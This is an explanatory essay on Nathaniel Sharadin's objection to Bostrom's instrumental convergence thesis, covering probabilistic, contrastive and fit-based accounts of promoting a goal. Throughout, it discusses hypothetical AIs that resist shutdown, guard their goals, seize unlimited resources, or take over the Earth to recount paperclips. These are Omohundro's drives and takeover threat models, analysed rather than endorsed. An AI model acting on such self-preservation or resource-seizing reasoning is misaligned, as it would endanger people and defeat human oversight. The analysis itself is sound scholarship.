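# Sharadin's promotionalist challenge to instrumental convergence

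## Bostrom's argument and what it assumes about promoting a goal

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same few means, because things such as survival and resources help with so many goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea central to his case that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could be dangerous even if nobody had given it a hostile goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that Bostrom relies on actions "promoting" a goal without a principled account of what promotion is. Philosophers have developed two main accounts, and Sharadin argues that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow on either of them.

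Sharadin grants the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that intelligence puts almost no limit on what an agent might want. He also accepts promotionalism, the view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of its goals. But he denies that pursuing enormous amounts of resources promotes nearly any goal, a further claim that Bostrom needs to conclude that there is a danger.

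### Bostrom's two theses

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it serves one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to become a doctor has an instrumental reason to study chemistry, whether or not they enjoy it.

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) contains both theses at issue. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, whatever its level of intelligence. For example, an AI might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate decimals of pi forever. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This narrow definition makes the thesis much easier to defend. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall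 on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom does not need to settle whether it is, because the man could still be a superb planner.

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which combinations are possible, so it doesn't imply anything about which goals real systems are likely to have.

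Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis to argue that we can predict some of a superintelligence's behavior, even though orthogonality alone might seem to make this impossible. He claims that some means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He proposes five such means: surviving, keeping one's present final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources.

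The agent that calculates decimals of pi has no hostility toward people, but it could produce more digits with more computers, which require matter and energy. People are made of matter, and they might also interfere. Bostrom therefore argues that in many situations the agent would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if it could, to eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with humans for as long as cooperation produced the most digits. Its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" if it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity.

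Bostrom gives two reasons why such an agent wouldn't stop acquiring resources once it had enough. First, with mature technology it could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including backups and defences. Second, once it could build probes that copy themselves, it could colonise much of the observable universe by launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would then have a reason to harvest resources elsewhere, to protect the planet better. Bostrom makes this claim about a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He concedes that an agent without an easy way to expand, or one competing with others of similar power, may find that more resources aren't worth the effort of acquiring them.

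### Omohundro's basic AI drives

Bostrom credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with two pioneering papers on the idea. The better known is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro calls a tendency a "drive" if it will be present in an advanced AI system unless someone explicitly counteracts it. An earlier paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), lists four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The Basic AI Drives* gives a longer list that begins with self-improvement.

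Omohundro set out the derivation in a ten-minute talk in March 2008 and posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He begins with any system that picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. If such a system can improve its own algorithms, it has a strong motive to do so, because it would perform better from then on. But a careless change could alter its goals, and it would then perform badly from then on, judged by its current goals. It therefore needs an accurate model of how it works and an explicit statement of its goals before it modifies itself.

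A system with several goals also has to weigh them. Omohundro's robot, for example, may have to choose between playing chess and playing checkers. Economists usually represent such preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. Omohundro appeals to the expected utility theorem, according to which an agent is open to exploitation and can lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and burn fuel without becoming better off. Markets and natural selection weed out only the irrationalities that some competitor is already exploiting. Omohundro thinks a machine that can inspect its own design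 will look for all its irrationalities and remove those that can be removed with few enough resources, so it will come to approximate the rational agent of economic theory.

Omohundro derives the remaining drives by asking what such an agent would do. It will protect its utility function, because a successor with a different function would work for something else. His example is a book-loving agent that someone turns into a book-burner. It will guard against corruption of its scorekeeping. A chess robot whose utility depends on an internal count of games won could raise the count, but one that cares about actual games would gain nothing by doing so. It will resist being switched off, since a chess robot can't play while it is off. And it will seek space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of these helps with almost all goals. Omohundro admits that an agent might sometimes change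 its utility function, for instance by adding a taste for revenge and letting its rivals see it, to deter them.

The last of these drives, for resources, is the one that matters for Sharadin, and Omohundro's case for it relies little on the expected utility theorem. In the talk, he gives it one sentence of support, roughly that more resources make almost any goal easier to pursue. Sharadin asks whether a claim like this is true.

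Bostrom adopts the underlying idea with some changes. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have good instrumental reasons to file tax returns, for example, but no drive to do so. He also doubts that agents have a strong general reason to remove every incoherence from their beliefs. An agent that doesn't expect to ever meet a clever bookmaker loses little by keeping some.

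Sharadin criticizes Bostrom's version of the argument and cites Omohundro only in a footnote listing variations on it. The argument he reconstructs therefore does not use expected utility, though a defender of Bostrom can appeal to it in reply.

### The argument in three steps

Sharadin illustrates promotionalism with the example of an umbrella. Suppose he wants to stay dry in the rain and has a working umbrella. Opening it promotes his goal, so he has an instrumental reason to open it. He would have no such reason if the umbrella were full of holes, because opening it would not promote his goal, or if he would rather get wet. He says almost everyone accepts this much about instrumental reasons.

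According to promotionalism, an agent's reasons depend on its goals, and according to orthogonality, an intelligent agent's goals could be anything. Sharadin points out that we can still say something about the reasons of an unknown intelligent agent, because agents with very different goals can share a reason if some action promotes all or nearly all of those goals. For example, every agent would have a reason to press a magic button that immediately achieved one of the goals of whoever pressed it.

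Philosophers have often argued this way, mostly for welcome conclusions. Sharadin mentions Kant, who on one common reading argued that everyone has a reason to want a world where people help each other, because any limited being will sometimes need help. John Rawls held that people need certain "primary goods" whatever their idea of a good life. Christine Korsgaard argues that every rational agent has reason to value its own capacity to set goals, and she tries to derive a commitment to morality from this. Mark Schroeder, who thinks all practical reasons are instrumental, hopes to make room for moral reasons by pointing to actions that would serve anyone's goals. Epistemic instrumentalists, who think reasons for belief are also instrumental, reply to their critics that believing what the evidence supports is useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom makes the same kind of argument about resources.

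Sharadin reconstructs it as follows:

1. *Promotionalism.* A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to seek extreme levels of physical resources if and only if, and because, doing so promotes one of its goals.
2. *Dangerous Convergent Promotion.* Seeking extreme levels of physical resources does promote a superintelligent agent's goals, almost regardless of what they are.
3. *Dangerous Convergent Instrumental Reason.* Therefore a superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to seek extreme levels of physical resources, almost regardless of its goals.

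The argument is valid. Let E be the set of exceptional goals, those that seeking extreme resources does not promote. Take any superintelligent agent with a goal outside E. Seeking extreme resources promotes that goal, and by promotionalism an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, so this agent has a reason to seek extreme resources. If E is tiny, that covers almost every goal such an agent could have. If E is large, Dangerous Convergent Promotion is false, and the argument shows nothing about superintelligent agents in general. (An agent with several goals needs only one of them to fall outside E.)

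Orthogonality explains why Dangerous Convergent Promotion has to cover so many goals, though it is not one of the argument's premises. Bostrom could ignore most of them if high intelligence led to benevolent goals.

Sharadin mainly disputes one premise, Dangerous Convergent Promotion. He accepts promotionalism, and he notes that the argument needs only half of it, the claim that promoting a goal is enough to give an agent a reason. He also assumes for the sake of argument that the reason in the conclusion would be dangerous, since an agent seeking extreme resources could well deny humans access to them.

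### How closely the reconstruction follows Bostrom

Bostrom's formal statement of his thesis is about "a wide range" of final goals and situations. Sharadin's premise is stronger because it is about almost any goal. If extreme resources helped with six hundred goals out of a thousand, that would be a wide range but not almost all of them. Bostrom also uses the stronger wording in the sentence that introduces the thesis, where he writes of objectives that are useful for "almost any final goal". Sharadin acknowledges the looser phrasing in a footnote, where he agrees that a single odd goal would not refute Bostrom.

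A second difference is that Bostrom predicts that many agents are likely to pursue certain means, while Sharadin concludes only that agents have a reason to pursue them. An agent can fail to act on a reason because it doesn't notice it or has a better reason to do something else. Bostrom addresses the first possibility by saying that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their instrumental reasons. Sharadin sets aside the strength of the reasons and asks only whether they exist.

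These differences affect Sharadin's argument in opposite ways. The thesis he targets makes a stronger claim about goals than Bostrom's formal thesis does, so he could refute it without refuting the claim that a wide range of goals, though not almost all, make resources worth seeking. But his target also makes a weaker claim about reasons, which helps him, because if most possible agents had no instrumental reason at all to seek extreme resources, Bostrom could hardly predict that they would seek them as a means to their goals.

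Bostrom's formal thesis is that the "attainment" of resources would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal. Sharadin's premise also differs slightly from this, since it concerns acting to acquire resources rather than having them. A fortune may help a person who would do badly by chasing one, and Sharadin later uses this difference.

### Why the premise looks obvious

Sharadin admits that Dangerous Convergent Promotion is intuitive, and he illustrates its appeal with the example of energy. An agent can use electricity directly for many purposes. If it has more than it can use, it can sell the surplus and spend the money on whatever else its goals require. As long as there is someone to trade with, or some store of value to trade into, more energy always seems useful.

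Sharadin thinks this is too little to go on, given what people might do if they believed the conclusion. They might decide not to build such systems, let only governments build them, or start digging bunkers. He wants to know what promotion is before anyone acts on a judgment about what promotes a goal. Bostrom's phrase about increasing "the chances of the agent's goal being realized" suggests that an action promotes a goal by making its achievement more probable. But the energy example doesn't settle what baseline that probability should be compared with, and the truth of Dangerous Convergent Promotion may depend on the baseline.

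## Two accounts of what it is to promote a goal

The dispute over baselines comes from the philosophy of reasons. On Humean theories, people have reasons to do only what promotes one of their desires, so Humeans have to explain what promoting a desire is. Philosophers who reject these theories also need an explanation if they think some reasons are instrumental. Most of the literature is about desires, but Sharadin treats desires and goals alike for this purpose.

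Probability is the natural place to start. Suppose you want $100 and have a 0.2% chance of getting it if you do nothing. A ticket in a fair lottery, with 100 tickets and a $100 prize, would raise your chance to 1%, and that seems to be why buying one promotes your desire. Probabilistic accounts generalise from cases like this:

*An action promotes goal G if and only if pr(G | action) > B.*

Here pr(G | action) is the probability that the agent achieves G given that it performs the action, and B is the baseline. Sharadin finds three main proposals for B in the literature and gives a counterexample to each.

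### Three baselines and their counterexamples

Mark Schroeder proposed comparing the action with doing nothing:

*pr(G | action) > pr(G | the agent does nothing)*

This fits the umbrella example and explains why opening an umbrella under a canopy promotes nothing, because you would stay dry there anyway. Now suppose Artie has applied for a job at Princeton, and someone has fixed the outcome so that he will get the job unless he does something, such as asking how his application is going. Doing nothing is the only way to get the job. Yet on Schroeder's baseline it can't promote his goal, because the probability of getting the job if he does nothing is not greater than itself.

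Luke Elson's *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* (2019) calls this the "sticky baseline" problem. If promoting a goal means exceeding some baseline, an agent can never have a reason to stay at it. But someone who will receive £1,000 for doing nothing for ten minutes plainly has a reason to do nothing.

Stephen Finlay's baseline is the agent's not performing the action in question:

*pr(G | action) > pr(G | the agent does not perform the action)*

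In the counterexample, Artie can email the department chair, the dean or the president of the college. The chair or the dean would give him the job, but the president would not. If Artie doesn't write to the chair, he will write to the dean. He is therefore certain to get the job whether or not he writes to the chair, so on Finlay's baseline writing to the chair does not promote his goal. But Sharadin thinks any plausible account must count guaranteeing a goal as promoting it. The case is modelled on one that Jeff Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo published in 2011, in which Debbie can press any of three buttons, two of which would satisfy her desire.

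The third baseline is the probability just before the action. In *Simple Probabilistic Promotion* (2018), Eden Lin proposes that to promote something is to make it more likely than it was:

*pr(G) just after the action > pr(G) just before it*

On Lin's account, the action must also cause the increase. In Sharadin's counterexample, Artie has the job and hopes for tenure. He is conscientious, so he will probably publish regularly, but he might publish only occasionally or not at all.

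| Plan | Probability that Artie adopts it | Chance of tenure if he does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish regularly | .88 | .95 | .836 |
| Publish sporadically | .10 | .75 | .075 |
| Never publish | .02 | .001 | .00002 |

The products add up to about .911, which is Artie's chance of tenure before he settles on a plan. Publishing regularly raises it to .95 and so promotes his goal. Publishing sporadically lowers it to .75, so on Lin's account it works against his goal. Sharadin calls this absurd. Artie has most reason to publish regularly, but he surely has some reason to publish sporadically, since that would still give him a good chance of tenure.

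The verdict also depends on what Artie was likely to do. If the probabilities of his publishing regularly and never publishing were swapped, his prior chance of tenure would fall to about .095, and sporadic publication would then promote his goal. If he were certain to publish regularly, his prior chance would already be .95, and even regular publication wouldn't promote his goal. Elson uses this kind of case to argue against Lin that an agent's reason to do something shouldn't disappear because the agent is sure to do it.

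### The contrastive repair

Finnur Dellsén and Sharadin proposed a single remedy for all these cases in 2019. Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit*, drop the search for one baseline and compare each action with a named alternative:

*Doing X rather than Y promotes G if and only if pr(G | X) > pr(G | Y).*

Doing nothing rather than asking about his application promotes Artie's getting the job. So does writing to the chair or the dean rather than the president. Writing to the chair rather than the dean doesn't, which seems right, because either email would get him the job. Publishing sporadically rather than never promotes getting tenure (a probability of .75 against .001), but publishing sporadically rather than regularly does not (.75 against .95). How likely Artie is to choose each plan no longer matters.

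People often say that an action promotes a goal without naming an alternative. Sharadin and Dellsén treat this as shorthand, where the contrast is clear from the conversation. Someone who says that buying a lottery ticket promotes your desire for money normally means buying it rather than not buying it. Sharadin and Dellsén think this default helps to explain why Finlay chose the baseline he did. On their account, instrumental reasons are contrastive too. For example, Artie has a reason to write to the chair rather than the president, but no reason to write to the chair rather than the dean.

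### Objections to the repair

Some philosophers deny that the counterexamples show anything wrong with a fixed baseline. In *On Promoting the Dead Certain*, Stefan Fischer (2017) imagines that he wants to read a letter today. He could fetch it from the post box, but if he doesn't, his wife will bring it to him. Fetching it would cause him to get what he wants, but it would make no difference to whether he gets it, so he sees no reason to fetch it. In ordinary life, causing an outcome and making it more probable go together. Fischer argues that our intuitions about promotion are therefore a poor guide in the odd cases where one happens without the other.

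This is a fair answer to the email case, at least if all that matters is what would have happened otherwise. It doesn't help with Artie's first predicament, where doing nothing determines whether he gets the job.

Lin also rejects the idea that causing an outcome is enough to promote it. The blog post *Against the "Sufficiency Principle" of Agential Promotion* (2015) reports that Lin thinks many, perhaps most, of the philosophers in the debate are committed to this idea. Elson gives an example that supports Lin. Smith will be dead by the end of the century whatever anyone does, so shooting him today would cause him to be dead by then but wouldn't promote that outcome.

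Lin admits that cases like Artie's tenure are awkward, but suggests that the result may be worth accepting if the account fits into a good theory of reasons. Elson finds a partial defence. If there are reasons against actions as well as reasons for them, Lin can say that Artie has a reason against publishing sporadically and a much stronger reason against never publishing, which puts the three plans in the right order. This weakens Sharadin's charge of absurdity. Elson still rejects Lin's account, because it implies that an agent who is certain to take the best option has no reason in favour of taking it.

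Elson's own proposal keeps a fixed baseline but sets it as low as possible:

*An action promotes G if and only if pr(G | action) > pr(G | some other action the agent could perform).*

On Elson's account, any option better than the worst available one promotes the goal. For Artie, doing nothing is better than doing something, writing to the chair is better than writing to the president, and publishing sporadically is better than never publishing, so all three promote his goals. It matters whether he can write to the president, but not how likely he is to do so. If he could write only to the chair or the dean, he would get the job whatever he did, so neither email would promote his getting it.

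An action promotes a goal in Elson's sense exactly when, in the contrastive sense, doing it rather than at least one available alternative promotes that goal. The two accounts also agree about which of two actions does more for a goal. They disagree about whether "this action promotes that goal" is a complete claim. Elson thinks it is. He argues that the main reason to adopt a contrastive account was that every fixed baseline had failed, so a fixed baseline that works would remove that reason.

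A drawback of this account is that it makes reasons very easy to have. Suppose you have $10,000 and want $20,000 in ten years. In Elson's example, your chance is .7 if you invest the money, .3 if you put it in a savings account, .1 if you do nothing, .05 if you give half of it to charity, and .01 if you give it all away. Giving half to charity leaves you a better chance than giving everything, so it promotes your goal of doubling your money. Elson accepts this, but says that you also have reasons not to give half, and that normally only those are worth mentioning. But if you badly wanted to donate something to your old college, your wish to double your money would be a good reason to give half rather than all. A contrastivist can explain this judgment just as well, without claiming that giving money away promotes having more of it.

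In a footnote, Sharadin suggests that Elson's account would also undermine Bostrom's argument, because seeking extreme resources will rarely outrank all of an agent's other options. But Elson requires an action to outrank only one of them, which makes it much easier for the action to count as promoting a goal.

Behrends and DiPaolo are more pessimistic about the whole approach. In *Probabilistic promotion revisited* (2016), they reject the three baselines then available and argue that defenders of probabilistic accounts haven't adequately explained what kind of probability they mean, for example objective chance or the agent's own degree of confidence. Sharadin and Dellsén allow both. Objective chances determine which actions in fact promote a goal, and an agent's own probabilities determine which actions promote it from that agent's point of view.

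### Promotion as better fit

The fit-based account defines promotion without using probability. It starts from a familiar contrast between beliefs and goals. A belief is true if it matches the world, whereas someone with a goal tries to make the world match the goal. Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, suggests that an action promotes a desire when it makes the world match the desire more closely.

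To state this precisely, take the set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be, and order them by how well they match the content of a goal G. Write w₁ ≻ w₂ when w₁ matches G strictly better than w₂. Then:

*An action promotes G if and only if w(action) ≻ w(actual),*

where w(action) is the world in which the agent performs the action and w(actual) is the actual world just before it. In Sharadin's example, Sia wants to count all the grains of sand on a beach. A world where she has counted 99% of them fits her goal better than one where she has counted half, and each further grain she counts promotes it. Two worlds can also fit equally well. If Julie wants six bars of chocolate and has them, her desire fits the world equally well whichever party wins the White House.

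The reason for bringing in fit is that people seem able to promote goals they can't achieve. Sharadin first used such goals against Justin Coates, who had tried in *An Actual-Sequence Theory of Promotion* to defend the probabilistic view against Behrends and DiPaolo's cases. Coates's baseline is a desire's "intrinsic" probability of satisfaction, which leaves out facts such as what the agent would otherwise have done. Sharadin replied that some desires have no chance of being satisfied. Nobody can finish living forever, yet someone who wants to live forever seems to have a reason to take a pill that adds a thousand years to their life. The pill leaves the probability of satisfying the desire at zero but brings the world closer to what they want.

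His later example is the goal of achieving nothing. This goal is impossible, because achieving it would be achieving something. Still, frustrating one of your other goals would seem to bring you closer to it.

DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, suspect that other desires produce these intuitions. A person who wants to live forever almost certainly also wants to live another thousand years, and the pill satisfies that desire outright. Without any such related desires, it is no longer obvious that the person has any reason to take the pill. Lin makes a similar objection to the example of someone who wants none of their desires satisfied. If this person has no related desires, then even the slightest unpleasantness in taking a desire-frustrating pill would outweigh any supposed reason to take it. Sharadin and Dellsén don't share that intuition. They compare two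 pills, one of which frustrates one more desire than the other. If neither pill promotes the impossible desire, the agent has no more reason to take the stronger one, a result they find bewildering and Elson finds entirely natural.

Elson tries to settle the dispute with a case in which neighbouring desires are unlikely. In it, he is in Montreal and longs to drive across Canada and watch the sun set over the Pacific. No more fuel is available anywhere, and he has just enough to reach Saskatchewan, about halfway. Driving there seems to bring the world closer to the one he wants than staying at home would, but he has no reason to set off. This seems a fairer test than the pills, and it counts against the fit account. A defender could deny that the drive improves the fit, but would then have to explain why the pills do.

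Fit alone also can't explain promotion, as Sharadin recognised from the start. If you want to go to the State Fair and your car is out of petrol, filling the tank promotes your desire, although a world where you are at home with a full tank fits that desire no better than one where the tank is empty. He therefore allowed an action to promote a desire either by improving the fit or by raising the probability of satisfaction. But suppose Annie wants 100 bars of chocolate, has 49, and can swap them all for a 1% chance of 100. The swap raises her probability of getting 100 bars from zero to 1%, so on this account it promotes her desire, even though she will almost certainly end up with nothing.

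Sharadin and Dellsén solve this by combining probability and fit. They score each possible outcome from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the desire. An action's expected fit is the average of these scores, weighted by each outcome's probability given the action. Doing X rather than Y promotes the desire if X has the higher expected fit. If Annie's score is the share of the 100 bars she has, keeping her 49 bars has an expected fit of .49 and the swap has one of .01, so the swap doesn't promote her desire.

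Their 2019 paper defends this combined account rather than the purely probabilistic one. In his paper on Bostrom, Sharadin takes no position on whether a fit-based account is correct, and he considers the simple version, without probabilities, separately from contrastive probability.

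## Whether seeking extreme resources promotes almost any goal

If an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative, then Sharadin's target premise is incomplete. "Seeking extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal" needs a "rather than" clause. Bostrom needs an alternative that makes the premise true and the reason it supports dangerous. Sharadin argues that no alternative does both, because the premise is true only for alternatives where the reason isn't dangerous.

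### Brett and the poison

Sharadin introduces the problem with a man called Brett. Suppose someone warns you that Brett has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever he wants, and defends the warning like this:

1. Brett has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people if and only if, and because, doing so promotes one of his goals.
2. Almost whatever Brett's goals are, cooking and eating people rather than cooking and eating poison promotes them.
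3. Therefore Brett has an instrumental reason to cook and eat people, almost whatever his goals are.

The second premise is plausible, since eating poison would ruin nearly all of Brett's plans unless he wanted to die. But the argument is no reason to avoid him. It supports only the conclusion that he has a reason to eat people *rather than poison*, which would matter only if he were likely to face a choice between just those two.

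The conclusion sounds alarming because it doesn't mention the poison. Anyone who hears only that Brett has a reason to eat people will use the default comparison that Sharadin and Dellsén describe, and compare eating them with leaving them alone. The second premise doesn't support that comparison. Sharadin doesn't explain the alarm in quite this way.

### Extreme resources rather than none, or rather than moderate

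Sharadin then tries two alternatives in Bostrom's premise, the first of which is seeking no resources. He finds it very plausible that seeking extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, whether or not the agent is superintelligent. But the resulting reason resembles Brett's. It would lead a rational agent to do something dangerous only if the agent had to choose between extreme resources and nothing. That is a single, unusual situation, and Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of them.

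The second alternative is seeking moderate resources. A reason to seek extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be dangerous in many situations, at least if people are safe only while the agent's acquisitions stay moderate. But Sharadin says it is "simply false" that seeking extreme rather than moderate resources promotes almost any goal, because many goals are just as likely to be achieved with moderate resources. His example is buying a stick of gum right now at the corner store, where a dollar gives him as good a chance as a million dollars. Extreme resources hinder other goals, such as belonging to the middle class.

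The figures below are invented to illustrate the comparisons, and the goal about Mars is not one of Sharadin's examples. Each figure is the probability that an agent achieves the goal if it seeks that level of resources.

| Goal | No resources | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a stick of gum | .05 | .99 | .99 |
| Belong to the middle class | .05 | .80 | .02 |
| Move Mars to a new orbit | 0 | 0 | .30 |

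Seeking extreme resources promotes the first and third goals compared with seeking none, but only the third compared with seeking moderate resources. The .99 figure for gum also favors Bostrom, because it presupposes that the agent already has its fortune. Someone who set out to make a million dollars before going to the store would not be buying gum right now.

Sharadin adds that we could make the choice between extreme resources and none very rare, for example by guaranteeing every agent, human or artificial, a basic income that covered moderate resources. He argues that if such a simple measure could remove the danger, then Bostrom hasn't shown that superintelligent agents are an existential danger whatever they want. He isn't proposing the basic income as a safety policy.

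A basic income would work only for some goals, however. An agent that received one would still have a reason to seek more if more would help. The income would satisfy the gum buyer, but it would not restrain an agent that wanted to move Mars. So the remark about basic income relies on Sharadin's other claim, that moderate resources are enough for many goals.

### Small gains in probability

Bostrom argues that modest resources are almost never quite enough. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers an AI whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. The AI might not stop after building one factory and making them, because a sensible agent that learns from evidence never becomes completely certain of an ordinary fact about the world, including the fact that it has made a million paperclips. It could always make a few more in case it had somehow failed, and Bostrom thinks it would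 lose nothing by doing so.

Asking for *exactly* one million paperclips would stop the AI from making extra ones, but it could still count them repeatedly and inspect each one for defects. It could also build an unlimited amount of computing hardware to think of mistakes it might have overlooked, such as having hallucinated the whole production run. Bostrom says the same about a goal of making between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips, because an agent that is indifferent between totals in that range would still never be certain that it had hit the range.

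A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem*, calls this difficulty the over-verification problem and offers another example. An AI wants only three luxury goods: a designer suit, a handbag and a watch. After getting all three, it might turn the Earth into computers to improve its chances of spotting a fake.

This is a serious objection to Sharadin, because on the contrastive account any increase in probability counts as promotion, however small. If an agent's chance of success is .999999 with moderate resources and .9999995 with extreme resources, then seeking extreme resources rather than moderate ones promotes its goal. Sharadin needs extreme resources to leave the chance of success unchanged or lower it. Even his gum buyer might benefit from a fortune, since he could have a second stick ready in case he dropped the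 first.

But acquiring resources can also make an agent less likely to succeed. A simple calculation, which neither Bostrom nor Sharadin gives, shows how the two effects combine. Let *a* be the probability that seeking extreme resources would turn a failure into a success, and *b* the probability that it would turn a success into a failure, in both cases compared with what would happen if the agent sought moderate resources. Then:

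*pr(G | seek extreme) − pr(G | seek moderate) = a − b*

Compared with seeking moderate resources, seeking extreme ones promotes the goal only if *a*, the probability that expanding would save a project that would otherwise fail, is greater than *b*, the probability that it would ruin one that would otherwise succeed. And *a* can't be greater than the probability of failing with moderate resources. If that probability is one in a million, then a one-in-100,000 chance that expanding would ruin the project is ten times the largest possible gain. So the more reliable the moderate plan is, the smaller the risk needed to outweigh the benefit of expanding.

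Expansion could ruin a project by disrupting or delaying it. The forum post describes an AI that has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. If it took over the planet to check its count, it might cause a geological disaster or provoke people into fighting back, and either could disrupt the next year's production. The post argues that such events, though unlikely, are still more likely than a miscount after thousands of recounts. On delay, *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that a superintelligence would prefer faster plans, all else being equal, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century.

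These risks don't always favour restraint. An AI with a yearly quota also faces the risk that people will shut it down next year, and extra resources might help it prevent this. If people already posed no threat to it, provoking them would do it little harm.

An agent can also carry out the modest plan first and expand only afterwards. If its goal is merely to have made a million paperclips at some time, nothing that happens later can undo a success, so *b* is zero and Bostrom is right that the agent has nothing to lose. The forum post makes a similar point about the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow says that gathering resources would keep you waiting. The post replies that the AI could bring the milk first and then convert the Earth into computers to confirm that it had brought it.

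The post suggests giving such goals a deadline. If the AI has to deliver the milk within ten minutes, after ten minutes it has either succeeded or failed, and checking can't change that. Checking promotes the goal only if the agent can still correct a mistake, so *a* is zero once the deadline has passed. The gum buyer's "right now" has the same effect. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, likewise notes that short time horizons and goals that require few resources make long-term investment in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task.

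Even a deadline may not remove every reason to seek more resources, though the post doesn't discuss this. An agent that is never certain of any ordinary fact can't be certain that its clock is right, so it might see a tiny chance that the ten minutes aren't over and that a fresh quart would still count. Bostrom's reasoning would then apply again, but the possible gain would be far smaller, and almost any risk would outweigh it.

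Bostrom also makes his case easier to argue by comparing continued activity with halting. An agent that wants to be surer it has made a million paperclips could continue in a moderate way, recounting them with one computer instead of filling the galaxy with computers. The comparison that matters for danger is between one computer and a galaxy of them, and most of the benefit of checking would come from the first few checks. Bostrom could reply that a galaxy of computers might still catch some error that one would miss. That may be true, but it is a much smaller gain than the one he describes.

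Bostrom states the conditions more carefully in a note in his 2012 paper. He says that an agent that wanted to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources and testing the paperclips without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent". He adds that the benefits of each further test would fall steeply, and that the agent would continue only as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

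Two kinds of drawback could stop such an agent from expanding, and they bear differently on Sharadin's argument. If expansion made the 32 paperclips less likely, it might not promote the goal. But if expansion only took resources away from a second goal, such as writing poetry, it could still promote the first. The agent would then have a reason to expand but a stronger reason not to. The forum post gives this kind of explanation for why people don't check their achievements forever: they have other things to do, and some of their goals, such as preserving biodiversity, conflict with using up every resource. This explains their behavior well, but it doesn't show that they have no reason to keep checking.

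Bostrom's argument therefore removes some of Sharadin's counterexamples. It works best against easy goals without deadlines, especially if an agent can expand with little effort or risk once it seems to have succeeded. It works less well against goals with short deadlines, and worst against humble goals. An agent that wants to belong to the middle class can't secure that goal by acquiring a galaxy, because owning a galaxy would put it outside the middle class.

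### How much depends on the contrastive account

Sharadin presents the dilemma as a result of adopting the contrastive account. But anyone choosing the best of several options has to compare them, whether or not they accept that account. Suppose an agent can seek no resources, moderate resources or extreme resources, and wants only to make its goal as probable as possible. It has to seek extreme resources only if they give it a better chance than either alternative. If moderate resources give it an equal chance, it can choose either, and if they give it a better chance, it will choose them. This conclusion depends only on the three probabilities and requires no theory of what promotion is.

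The other accounts of promotion can be used to test whether seeking extreme resources promotes a goal, though Sharadin doesn't do this. According to the table, the chance of buying gum is .05 with no resources and .99 with either moderate or extreme resources. Schroeder's account compares an action with doing nothing. If we treat doing nothing as seeking no resources, seeking extreme resources promotes the goal on this account. It also does on Elson's account, because it is better than the worst option. On Finlay's account, the answer depends on what the agent would do otherwise. If the agent would otherwise seek moderate resources, seeking extreme ones doesn't promote the goal.

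The accounts differ on whether the agent has a reason to seek extreme resources, but not on how dangerous it is. On Schroeder's and Elson's accounts, the agent has just as much reason to seek moderate resources, and nothing in its goal makes it favour the extreme option. The premise that Sharadin rejects could therefore be true of this agent without giving anyone reason to fear the agent.

The contrastive account is still useful because it prevents an easy mistake. A reader can agree that resources help with almost any goal while thinking of an agent that has none, and then conclude that an agent with plenty would want more. Sharadin's version of the premise makes this change of comparison visible, but it doesn't show that moderate resources are enough for many goals. He supports that claim with examples such as the gum, which would be just as persuasive to someone who had never heard of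 contrastive promotion.

The account helps Bostrom in one respect. Even a one-in-a-million improvement counts as promotion, so the argument from small gains threatens Sharadin more than it would if promotion required a substantial improvement. Sharadin and Dellsén describe a way to distinguish small gains from large ones, though they don't endorse it as their own account of degrees. An action would promote a desire in proportion to the difference it makes to the probability of satisfying it. Giving a chocolate lover a bar would then promote their desire far more than giving them one of a million tickets in a lottery for a bar. Likewise, an agent that filled the galaxy with computers to recount its paperclips would promote its goal only very slightly.

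### Resources and fit

On the fit-based account, Bostrom's premise means that, for almost any goal, a world where the agent seeks extreme resources fits the goal better than the actual world does just before the agent seeks them.

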